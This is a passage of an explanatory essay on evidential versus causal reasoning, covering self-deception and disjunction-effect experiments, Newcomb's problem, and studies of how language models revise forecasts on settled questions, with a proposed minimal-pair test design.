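Other researchers have found similar behavior outside the water-tank experiment. People adjust their answers to personality questionnaires, and even their pledges to charity, in ways that reflect well on them. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also cite an unpublished study by Dhar and Wertenbroch, who found that shoppers would pay relatively more for something virtuous, such as apples, when cookies were also on offer, which made choosing the apples evidence of self-control.

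### Why vagueness helps

If people deceive themselves by mistaking their own interference for an observation, self-deception should be harder when the interference is obvious. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. Participants were told to go as fast as they could. Some were also told that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Anyone in the second group who wanted evidence of their own intelligence had to disobey the instructions and slow down.

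The researchers also gave some participants precise values for their performance and others only vague descriptions. People deceived themselves only when the feedback was vague. Whether the feedback was informative about the trait made no difference.

A likely explanation is that an exact figure makes it hard for people to overlook that they slowed down, while a vague description lets them find an innocent reason for it. The cold-water test also made this easy, because there is no exact moment at which cold becomes intolerable. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that denial also came easily because most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so it doesn't occur to them that they might have changed it on purpose. Mele finds this plausible.

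These results suggest that people who draw conclusions from events they also influence should keep a record of what they did. For instance, an executive who has ordered staff to prepare for a celebration should record the order. Otherwise, the executive may take the cheerful mood in the office next week as a sign that the deal went through.

### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment was about elections. One vote almost never decides a large election, so political scientists have long wondered why so many people vote. The *voter's illusion* is the belief that by voting, a person can get like-minded people to vote too.

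The 315 undergraduates in this study imagined that they supported one of two parties in an invented country. As Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous reading notes, explains, each party had 4 million supporters, and there were another 4 million independent voters. The students read one of two theories about how the election would be decided:

- In one theory, supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, and the independents would decide the result.
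- In the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

A student's own vote has the same tiny effect on the result under either theory. But under the turnout theory, a student who votes can take this as a sign that the party's other supporters will vote too, and that the party will therefore win. Students who had read that theory were more likely to say they would vote and to think that their decision would influence other supporters.

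The evidence from one's own decision can look large compared with the decision's effect. Suppose a supporter knows as much about turnout as if they had watched 999 other supporters decide whether to vote. Their own decision is then one more observation, and the expected turnout is 0.1 percentage points higher if they vote than if they stay at home. Among 4 million supporters, that is a difference of 4,000 votes, while the supporter's decision adds only one.

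The tickle defence weakens the argument that evidential theory recommends voting for the sake of those 4,000 votes. People usually know before election day how strongly they feel about the parties and how much they dislike queuing. If those feelings are what they share with other supporters, they already have most of the evidence about whether those supporters will vote, and going to the polling station adds little.

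The election in the study was imaginary, and people may not vote as they say they would. Under the turnout theory, people might also say they would vote for a reason unrelated to evidence, such as feeling that the party needs its supporters more.

In a pair of studies published in 2004, the psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger tried to separate two motives for voting. One is the voter's illusion, and the other, which they called the belief in personal relevance, is the feeling that one's own vote matters regardless of what like-minded people do. They found signs of both. This makes it harder to tell from turnout alone how many people treat their own vote as a sign of what like-minded people will do, because people who overestimate what one vote can do would also turn out.

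### When trying spoils the sign

At a Stanford colloquium in 1993, the philosopher Kent Bach gave a medical example. Researchers had just reported that bald men had more heart disease, and Bach expected that some men who had never minded being bald would now start using a hair-growth drug. The leading explanation was that male hormones caused both. If so, a full head of hair is a sign of lower heart risk only in a man who didn't grow it with a drug.

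Buying the drug to protect the heart is a mistake under both causal and evidential theory. It is a mistake under evidential theory because a man who treats his baldness after reading a newspaper story isn't typical of people who show the sign naturally, and neither is a candidate who books a hall in order to have won. The cold-water students made the same error if they wanted better hearts. They decided to hold out for a longer or shorter time because of what an experimenter had told them, and the experimenter chose what to say without knowing anything about their hearts. Someone who accounted for that would have had no reason under either theory to endure the extra pain.

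Evidential theory could defend the students only if their change in tolerance was good evidence about their hearts. To believe that it was, they had to overlook that they had produced the change themselves, so their denials that they had tried to change it matter a great deal to this defense. Tversky told the colloquium that denying the attempt was "an essential step" in concluding that one was healthy.

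The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organized the colloquium, was more sympathetic. He thinks there are two kinds of rationality: acting to cause future benefits, for example by quitting smoking, and acting to provide evidence of a fate one can't affect. He considers the second kind equally valid, especially for people who can't know the causes of what will happen to them.

One example is the Calvinists, who held that God had already chosen whom to save. Good works couldn't earn salvation, but they were a sign of it, and Calvinists considered them as essential as Catholics did. Tversky and Quattrone argued in a 1985 article that a Calvinist might even have a stronger motive to behave well, because a Catholic can make up for a sin with good deeds or confession, while for a Calvinist a single sin is enough to prove damnation.

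Whether the Calvinist has a better defence than the cold-water students depends on how salvation works. If God's choice merely gives the saved a taste for virtue, a Calvinist can look inward for that taste, and forcing oneself to be good without it proves nothing. But if only the saved ever manage to live well, whatever their reasons for trying, then the effort is part of the sign, and looking inward can't replace it. The second case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an excellent predictor, and people will disagree about it for the same reasons.

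### Waiting for a grade before booking a holiday

People also make odd decisions when they can only wait for the news and can't influence it. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and been offered a cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the next day. They could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for another day. Some students read that they had passed, some that they had failed, and some that they wouldn't learn the result until after the original deadline.

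| What the student knew | Bought the holiday | Turned it down | Paid $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result not yet out | 32% | 7% | 61% |

More than half the students would have bought the holiday after either grade, but only a third bought it before the grade came out. Most of the others paid to wait, although the grade seemingly made no difference to what students chose.

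This appears to violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if you would prefer an option after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, you should prefer that option when you don't know. Information is worth paying for only if it might change what you do or if you enjoy having it.

The percentages alone don't prove that anyone violated the principle, because different students read each version. About half the students might want a holiday only as a reward for passing, and the other half only to recover from failing, so all of them would have a good reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir therefore asked another group what they would do if they passed and if they failed. Two-thirds gave the same answer both times. The grade would have mattered to only about a third, well short of the 61% who paid to wait.

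Tversky and Shafir explain this by proposing that people want a clear reason for what they do. Students who have passed an exam can go to Hawaii to celebrate, and students who have failed can go there to recover before retaking it. Students who don't know the result yet have neither reason, even though they will have one whatever the result is.

They found the same pattern with gambling. People imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could play it again. Of those who imagined winning the first round, 69% wanted to play again, as did 57% of those who imagined losing. When the coin had landed but they didn't yet know the result, only 38% did.

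Ziano and colleagues repeated both studies online with 890 people in 2021 and reproduced only the holiday result, according to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The effect can be measured with Cramér's V, which is 0 if people's answers don't depend on which version they read and 1 if they depend on it completely. For the holiday, V was 0.22 in the original study and 0.30 in the replication. For the gamble, V was 0.26 in the original study, but the replication's results weren't consistent with that value.

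People do not always put off decisions while a settled result is still secret. Someone who is tempted to wait for the announcement can easily check whether waiting makes sense by writing down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, they can act now.

### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky looked for similar behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. They sometimes told students what the other player had chosen. 3% of students cooperated with someone who had competed, and 16% cooperated with someone who had cooperated. But when students didn't know the other player's choice, 37% cooperated.

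They also gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem. After the students had played games on a computer, they told each one that a program had analyzed the student's choices and had already predicted the next one. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that the student would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. They also told the students that 92% of earlier players who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both.

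Of the students, 65% chose Box B alone and 35% took both boxes. The majority's choice is correct under evidential theory, because on the figures the students heard, taking Box B alone is worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and taking both is worth 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Taking both is correct under causal theory, because it is worth 20 points more whatever Box B contains.

Shafir and Tversky regard both results as failures to think through the possibilities one at a time. They argue that few people would leave 20 points behind if they could see what was in Box B, so it is odd to do so when the box is closed. They call this *quasi-magical thinking*, meaning that people act as if they could influence a finished event even though they would say they couldn't if asked.

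An evidential theorist can defend much of this behavior. Once students know what the other player did, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, so they should compete. Before they know, cooperating may be evidence that the other player has cooperated too, since that player is probably a similar student. The theory therefore allows students to cooperate before they know but not after, which is the pattern that looks irrational by the sure-thing principle. This defense doesn't work for the holiday. Paying $5 isn't evidence of a good grade, so evidential theorists also have to count waiting as a mistake for anyone who would make the same choice after either result.

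The defence is also less secure for the Prisoner's Dilemma than for the boxes. Shafir and Tversky told students the program's record, but not how often cooperators meet other cooperators. Some students may have cooperated because they thought it was the decent thing to do, and felt less obliged to once they knew what the other player had done.

A student could also take Box B alone without being sure that evidential theory is right. The forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* points out that in the standard problem, the stakes are so unequal that even modest confidence in a theory that recommends one box might justify taking it. In the laboratory version, evidential theory puts the advantage of one box at 167.5 points, and causal theory puts the advantage of both at 20. Someone who weighs each theory's advantage by how likely the theory is to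 be correct should take Box B alone if they give evidential theory more than about an 11% chance. (Causal theorists may reply that the 167.5 points aren't a real gain and so have no place in the sum.)

We can't tell from the students' choices which of these reasons they had, if any. Some may have suspected that the computer could still change what was in the box, in which case even causal theory could recommend taking only Box B.

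## How language models handle late evidence and causal direction

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make many forecasts. On a settled question, they could mistake a late event for a cause of the outcome, or make the opposite error and dismiss late news because it can't have caused the outcome. A brief search found no published experiment that tests for these errors by giving models news from after the outcome was settled, though one may exist.

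The available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of how models revise forecasts on questions that are mostly still open, from tests of causal reasoning, and from the designs of forecasting systems.

### Revising a forecast after news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' forecast revisions with those of people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They used 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. For each substantial comment on a question, they searched the preceding week's news and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment, which gave them 1,613 question-article pairs. For each pair, every model forecast the question once without the news and once with the headline. The researchers then checked whether the model's forecast had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and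 whether the human average had moved the same way.

The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were DeepSeek models that reason step by step before answering, and the other three were their ordinary counterparts. When the models stated probabilities, the best one matched the direction of the human revision 35% of the time and the worst 22%. Picking one of the three directions at random would match 33% of the time.

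Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models' revisions were usually too small. They suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short news item, but they did not test this explanation. The sizes of the human and model revisions are hard to compare because they converted a human forecast of 100% to a score of only 0.73, while a model's score could go up to 1.

The paper's comparison of directions may also be flawed. It defines the human score by the probability that people gave to the correct outcome, but the model's score by the probability of a yes. If the researchers applied those definitions as written, on every question that resolved no, a model that moved the same way as the humans would have counted as moving the opposite way.

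The models did better when the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to nearly 49%. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be producing two consistent probabilities, not only judging what the news means.

After closure, much of the news has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the forecast should often stay the same. When the three reasoning models stated probabilities, they were seldom right about when to leave a forecast unchanged. Giving the two larger models every news item so far, instead of only the latest, made them revise their forecasts more often when people had not. Their overall agreement with the human revisions fell from 35% to 32% for one model and from 34% to 30% for the other. A long run of irrelevant late stories might likewise lead a model to make unnecessary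 revisions.

That is an extrapolation, since the study did not record which questions were settled. Metaculus users keep forecasting until shortly before a question resolves, so some of the news probably arrived after closure. Human revisions are also an imperfect standard, because if people overreacted to an event that came too late to matter, a model could agree with them only by overreacting too.

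### When news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four larger models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with 25 in each of six subjects, all from January to July 2025. Each model answered every question with and without a set of up to ten news excerpts. Averaging the four models' accuracy gives:

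| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

The news made little difference overall, because gains in finance and sports roughly cancelled losses in technology and entertainment. GPT-5 was the only model that news made more accurate, from 63% to 66%, and it did not get worse in any subject. The other three lost between two and four points. News may therefore do less harm to more capable models, although GPT-5's gain is only five questions out of 150. Much stronger models have come out since.

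All the excerpts predated the question's creation, so the study did not test how models handle news published after a question closes. But Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and named three recurring mistakes, which would have different consequences on a settled question. They did not measure those consequences, so what follows about them is inference.

*Recency bias* is giving the newest articles too much weight. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, reasoning that the index was having trouble passing 6,000 and few trading days were left. After reading headlines about record highs, the model predicted the opposite. On a settled question, the newest articles describe events that came too late to affect the outcome, such as the crowd outside the courthouse, and a model with this bias would give them the most weight. Traces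 of the outcome also appear late, so the model would sometimes be right by accident.

*Rumour overweighting* is treating speculation as fact. One model predicted with 85% confidence that US tariffs on China would not be above 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that a rise to 150% was likely. That rumour was about what officials might do later, whereas a rumour about a sealed vote may come from someone who knows the result. Training a model to discount everything unconfirmed would fix the tariff forecast, but the model would then also ignore possible leaks, such as the overnight bets on María Corina Machado in 2025.

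*Definition drift* happens when news changes how a model interprets a question. One model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news excerpts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS, and the model changed its answer from yes, which was correct, to no. A model could similarly confuse a settled outcome with its announcement, and lower its probability that unemployment had risen because a strike might delay the figures.

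### The same evidence for a different question

The crowd outside the courthouse may help someone guess what the jury decided, but it doesn't help explain why. A model therefore has to work out whether a piece of late evidence helps explain an outcome or only helps infer it.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, tested a related skill by repeating the evidence word for word and changing only the causal question. In one example, two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before some of them adopted a new programme. This supports using one group as a comparison for the other when measuring the programme's effect on sixth-grade mathematics, but it doesn't address the effect on ninth-grade mathematics. For each question, the model had to say whether the evidence favored the claim, challenged it, left it unresolved or addressed a different question.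 The test had 49 pairs of questions, and a pair counted as solved only if both labels were right, so a model couldn't succeed by noticing only that the evidence sounded favorable. Two human reviewers, working independently, both chose the expected label on 94 of the 98 prompts.

Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved four pairs when the researchers took its highest-scoring answer. Someone choosing among the four labels at random would solve about three.

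They then used 144 other prompts to train a simple classifier to predict the right label from the model's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The classifier solved 21 of the 49 pairs for Qwen2.5, 21 for the newer Qwen3 and 18 for Llama 3.1. When they left the evidence out of Qwen2.5's prompts, the classifier solved none.

So Qwen2.5's hidden states seem to have contained more information about which question the evidence addressed than its answers showed. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' models judged the direction of news better than they set probabilities. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it had labelled examples to learn from. But a second classifier, which Kong and Li trained on the scores Qwen2.5 gave to the four possible answers, solved only eight pairs. They also point out that a hidden state can contain information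 that the model doesn't use to answer.

A forecaster on a settled question also needs to be good at *explaining away*, which means lowering the probability of one cause after learning of another, as when the sales party accounted for the ballroom booking. Five of the pairs involve the principle behind this. The question in each is whether holding a particular variable fixed creates a misleading link between a treatment and an outcome, which can happen if both influence that variable.

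The classifiers for Qwen2.5 and Llama each solved at least one of those five pairs, which is weak evidence of understanding. The test also collected labels rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a model that had raised its forecast from 40% to 73% because of the ballroom would go back to 40% after being told about the party.

### Newcomb-like questions

A model that acts for someone may also have to decide whether to treat its own act as evidence about a settled outcome. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. The current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right, and the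 benchmark's creators think a perfect or near-perfect score is possible. Anthropic includes the first group in an index of how well models reason about problems where nobody can check the answer by experiment.

One of the questions involves a common cause, like the banana and the migraine. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the dataset to measure how similar two models are, quotes a question about whether waking up late causes heart attacks, given a gene that causes both. A model that answers no could still make the opposite error and conclude that late risers are at no greater risk than anyone else. Checking for that error would require a second question about how likely a late riser is to have a heart attack. The paper classes the item as an attitude question, a type Epoch AI leaves out when it calculates accuracy.

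More is known about which decision theory models prefer. According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem if they were better at decision theory, and also if they were more capable in general. The post's author repeated some of these questions with models current in early 2026. As the title indicates, these models took one box. They apparently also chose to smoke when a gene causes both the liking for cigarettes and the cancer.

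*Functional decision theory* supports both answers, even though only one treats the choice as a reason to expect a good outcome. It tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or has been modelled. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the procedure, so the theory recommends taking one box. The gene involves no such model, so the theory gives no reason to give up smoking. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, the 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred this theory in all 100 trials.

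A model that consistently followed functional decision theory would not book a hall in order to have won an election, because the voters did not choose by modeling how the candidate decides whether to book one. Its preference for one box therefore does not suggest that it would choose diagnostic actions in ordinary cases. But these results are about what models say, and a model can endorse a theory without following it.

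A model's stated preference can also change with training. The same post describes an experiment that rewarded the model Kimi K2.6 for how it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. The training was about how to play a game, so the change doesn't suggest that Kimi became better or worse at telling causes from signs.

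For a model that only forecasts, as for any other observer, the choice between causal and evidential theory shouldn't matter at all.

### Systems that select evidence by cause

Many forecasting systems search for news before a model makes its forecast, and some try to favor news about causes. This is reasonable for open questions, where existing causes can help predict what will happen. But when the outcome is already settled, a system that kept only causes would throw away traces of it, such as leaks and hotel bookings.

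Other systems sort evidence only by date. *ForecastCompass* (2026), for example, lets the forecaster use evidence from before a question is resolved, and uses later evidence to help the system learn from its mistakes. Its basic definitions have no separate closure time, so news from between closure and announcement counts as ordinary evidence. The forecaster can therefore use traces of the outcome in that news, but the system doesn't help it recognize that some events came too late to affect the outcome.

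#### PROPHET's causal score

In Tao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, the aim was to build a benchmark from questions that the available news could actually help to answer. They collected 100 articles for each question and gave every article a score called its causal intervened likelihood:

score = P(correct answer | do(event happens)) − P(correct answer | do(event does not happen))

The event here is whatever the article reports. The main set contains the 99 questions with enough high-scoring articles, and a second set contains the other 53.

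Every trace scores zero under this definition. For example, making a company book a ballroom after its board has voted would not change the vote. A benchmark that applied the definition strictly would therefore count a settled question as unanswerable even if the news contained a reliable leak.

Nobody can intervene on past news, so Tao and colleagues estimated the scores from ordinary conditional probabilities that GPT-4o supplied. They adjusted for earlier events from roughly the preceding month. This can remove a misleading link between a reported event and the outcome if an earlier event caused both and is among the articles. If the outcome caused the reported event, the adjustment can't remove the link between them, and the method would treat that link as the event's effect on the outcome because it assumes that the outcome comes after all the news.

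The sealed board vote shows how far the definition and the estimate can differ. Suppose that the board approved the takeover, that GPT-4o supplied the right probabilities, and that there were no earlier articles to adjust for. With the same numbers as before, the scores would be:

| Event after the vote | Likelihood ratio | Score by definition | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire | 1 | 0 | 0 |
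| Director's speech | 1.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Ballroom booking | 4 | 0 | 0.49 |

The booking gets 0.49 because the probability of a yes is 73% with a booking and 24% without one. So the method would probably keep a good trace, but only because it wrongly counts the trace as a cause. This follows from the formulas, and the researchers did not test it.

Tao and colleagues measured whether high-scoring articles improve forecasts. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.160 when it read the ten highest-scoring articles and 0.212 when it read ten articles from an ordinary search. We can't tell from this whether the helpful articles described causes or traces, since both would help. The scores also depend on the correct answer, so the highest-scoring articles point toward it by construction. For this reason, they present the result as a limit on what better searching could achieve, not as a usable method.

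They correctly assume that a later event can't affect an earlier one, but they write this as P(earlier | later) = P(earlier) instead of P(earlier | do(later)) = P(earlier). The slip may not have affected their scores, but a forecaster built on the equation as written would ignore all late evidence about settled questions.

#### CHAIN's causal graph

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, describe a system that uses causal direction while it makes a forecast. A language model reads the news and draws a graph in which arrows show that one thing causes, enables or prevents another. The system follows chains of arrows to the outcome and calculates a causal estimate from them. It then combines this with a language model's own estimate:

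forecast = α × causal estimate + (1 − α) × model's estimate

The weight α is larger when the causal evidence is plentiful, strong and balanced between yes and no.

Evidence also loses weight as it ages, at a rate that depends on how close it is to the outcome in the graph. For a fact that is *t* days old, the basic weight is

weight = t^(−ρ/2)

where ρ runs from 0 for facts about the outcome itself to 1 for facts that are far away or have no path to it. The weight of an unconnected fact therefore falls to a third after nine days and a tenth after 100, while a fact about the outcome keeps its full weight.

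Only chains that end at the outcome count toward the causal estimate. If the graph is right, the arrow runs from the vote to the ballroom booking, so the booking isn't on any such chain and adds nothing to the estimate. The system also treats the booking as a fact with no path to the outcome, so its weight fades as fast as possible.

The trace can still affect the forecast through the model's own estimate, because the model is given a wider selection of events. Suppose the causal chains, all from before the vote, give 40%, the model's own estimate, which takes the booking into account, is 73%, and the chains' weight, α, is 0.3. The combined forecast is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 73%, or about 63%. If the system finds no causal chain, α is zero and the forecast stays at 73%. So CHAIN would lose part of the information in a trace only when it had also found evidence about causes.

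The result also depends on how the question is worded. If the question is whether the company will *announce* a takeover on Friday, booking a room helps bring about the announcement, so the model could reasonably draw a causal arrow from the booking to the announcement, even though the board's decision was already final.

To avoid counting the same story twice, the system drops the weaker of two chains that point the same way and share too many arrows. This should stop a forecast from rising again when a second newspaper copies the first one's report about the ballroom. But the system also adds weight to facts that appear in several records, so widespread copying could still give a story more influence.

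These effects on traces are inferences from the design. Liu and colleagues measured overall performance. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the system had an average Brier score of 0.179 on its four main datasets, compared with 0.244 for the model alone. Without the weighting by age and causal distance, the average over all eight datasets rose from 0.199 to 0.212. They did not report results with only the rule about where chains must end removed, or separate results for settled questions. The system could therefore be better on average but worse on questions where the best evidence is a leak.

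#### Asking a model for a causal map

A forecaster can ask a model in advance what would be most useful to find out, instead of filtering the news. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a *crux* as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They had models forecast the same events many times, extracted the cruxes from the disagreements, and compared them with the cruxes a model had predicted beforehand.

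The predictions were poor. The researchers sorted similar cruxes into groups and measured the share of groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. For 59 college basketball games, the share was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% if the labels had been shuffled at random. For 15 Metaculus questions, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for shuffled labels.

One of the eleven prompts used for the Metaculus questions tells the model to make a causal map, tracing the causes that lead "from current conditions to the event in question". If the question is already settled, no such path exists, because the event came before the current conditions. A model could still list causes from before closure, but nothing in the prompt would lead it to consider who knows the result or what those people would be doing differently.

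One of the other prompts asks what evidence would dramatically change the forecast, which could well bring up a trace. Reber and colleagues pooled the cruxes from all eleven prompts, so their results don't show whether the causal map misses traces more often than the other prompts do, and they didn't test the prompts on settled questions.

Their examples do suggest that models may name causes when predicting a disagreement, then disagree about signs of the outcome. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy, one predicted crux was whether it would keep enough cash, which is a cause. One actual crux involved its Altman Z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk calculated from a company's accounts. The score is evidence that bankruptcy may be coming, not a cause of it. The forecasts had also used web searches that the predicting model couldn't see,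 so this difference may come more from access to information than from a preference for causes.

CruxBench, a separate benchmark that Reber and colleagues describe, would suit settled questions better because it scores a crux by how far a prediction market moves when its answer comes out. A leak can move a market as much as a cause can, so a model would get credit for asking about either. The best model so far scores 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random.

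## How to test whether a forecaster makes the distinction

A forecaster who understands settled questions ignores some late news and reacts to the rest. Nobody seems to have published a test of this skill, but earlier studies used most of the methods it would need. The studies of updating compared models' forecasts with and without a news item, and *Same Evidence, Different Target* repeated the evidence word for word while changing the question. A test could combine these methods by keeping the news the same and changing only whether the question had already closed.

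### Four versions of one question

A test can use the earlier board vote, in which the directors mark ballots on Monday and the company announces the result on Friday. In the closed version of the question, Monday's ballots are final, while in the open version the directors can change them until Thursday evening. The two versions form a *minimal pair*, two test items that differ in only one feature.

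The forecaster then hears one of two pieces of news. One is the warehouse fire, this time on Wednesday. It is purely causal, because it can matter to the result only by changing the directors' minds. The other is the ballroom booking, a trace that an assistant left on Tuesday after seeing the ballots.

The fire should move the forecast only if the question is open. The booking should move it in both versions, but less in the open one, because the directors may still change their ballots. (In the open version, the booking is strictly a trace of the provisional ballots, which are good evidence of the final ones.)

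Here is a set of probabilities that gives the item exact answers:

- Monday's ballots favor the purchase with probability 40%.
- In the open version, the directors later reverse 15% of yes votes and 10% of no votes, so the probability of a final yes is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10, which is still 40%.
- The assistant books a ballroom after 60% of yes votes and 15% of no votes.
- If there is a fire while the directors can still change their ballots, they reverse half of all yes votes and no no votes. Fires are too rare to affect the starting forecast.

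| | Fire (purely causal) | Booking (trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% → 20% | 40% → 65% |
| Closed | 40% → 40% | 40% → 73% |

The 73% is the same calculation as for the earlier ballroom. The 65% allows for later reversals: 0.727 × 0.85 + 0.273 × 0.10.

### Scoring the movement

Changes in a forecast are naturally measured in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, whatever the starting forecast. In the closed version, the same standard therefore applies to a forecaster who began at 30% and one who began at 40%.

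Changes in plain probability are harder to compare. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models four increasing levels of evidence and measured how fast each forecast rose toward the right answer. They prove that if a forecast never moves away from the truth, its average rise per level can't exceed 0.4 × (1 − a), where a is the probability it first gave to the right answer. A model that starts at 90% on the right answer can therefore rise by an average of at most 0.04 per level, however well it uses the evidence.

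Log-odds have no such ceiling, but they exaggerate changes near 0 and 1. A move from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, so items work best when their starting probability is near the middle of the range.

Let L be a forecaster's average log-odds over repeated runs with a given news item. Let d be +1 if the news should raise the forecast and −1 if it should lower it. For causal news after closure, d is the direction in which the news would have pushed an open question. The two scores are

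unwarranted movement = d × [L(causal news) − L(irrelevant news)]

missed evidence = d × [correct movement − (L(trace) − L(irrelevant news))]

Zero is the best value for both. Negative missed evidence means that the forecaster overreacted to the trace.

The irrelevant news might be that a foreign football club has a new manager. The test includes it because some models revise a forecast whenever they read something new. Subtracting its effect leaves the part of the revision due to the fire or the booking.

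Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, ten runs with each news item would give the unwarranted-movement score a standard error of 0.18. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would reduce the variation. But *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the behavior under study and can bias the result.

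These are the scores that four imaginary forecasters would get on the closed version:

| Forecaster | After the fire | After the booking | Unwarranted movement | Missed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the distinction | 40% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores all late news | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Treats the question as open | 20% | 65% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Partly makes the distinction | 35% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.58 |

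The forecaster who ignores all late news gets a perfect score on the half of the test that uses fires, so a test with only fires would not reveal the mistake. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference between this forecaster and the one who treats the question as open, because they make opposite mistakes but get almost the same average (0.69 and 0.68).

Leaving the forecast unchanged in the closed version is a sign of understanding only if the same forecaster changes it in the open version. A forecaster who thinks that directors don't care about warehouses will stay at 40% after the fire in both versions.

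### Invented worlds and real questions

A question about an invented board has an exact answer because its writer chooses the causal graph and the probabilities. In a real company, nobody knows how often assistants book ballrooms after a no vote. The writer can also change one arrow in the graph at a time. For example, if the assistant booked the room without seeing the ballots or knowing anything about the directors, the correct movement falls from 1.39 to 0. And because the company doesn't exist, no model can have been trained on reports of the result.

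The disadvantage of stating every probability is that the item becomes close to a textbook exercise. A model might apply Bayes' rule perfectly here, yet fail to check when a vote took place when it reads about one in a newspaper. Some items should therefore leave out the numbers and mention the closure time only in passing, for example in a sentence about the company's rules. Without numbers, the correct response to the booking is known only roughly, but the correct response to the fire after closure is still exactly zero.

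Real questions test whether a forecaster can find the closure time and judge how strong a trace is:

| Question | Causal news that comes too late | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the award? | An earthquake makes a nominated relief charity famous | An outsider's betting price jumps overnight |
| Who won the count? | A burst water main closes roads in one candidate's best district | A candidate's staff cancel the victory party |
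| What was March unemployment? | A hurricane shuts factories in April | A minister with early access to the figure schedules a speech about jobs |
| Did the drug work? | A shortage stops patients from getting the drug after the last measurement | The company starts hiring sales staff |

Nobody can calculate the exact answers to these questions. A tester could use experts' estimates of the likelihood ratios, or wait for the outcomes and see who forecast them better. The second method needs a lot of questions.

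### Why it takes hundreds of outcomes

Suppose two forecasters hear about the fire after the ballots are final. One correctly stays at 40% and the other wrongly drops to 20%. There is a 60% probability that the board said no, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.16. The second forecaster is therefore likely to score better on a single question, but the first has the better average over many such questions, 0.24 against 0.28.

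The number of questions needed to detect a difference Δ in average Brier score is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / Δ]²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on the same question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If Δ is 0.02 and s is 0.15, then n = (2.8 × 7.5)², or about 440 questions. Halving the difference to 0.01 would quadruple the number.

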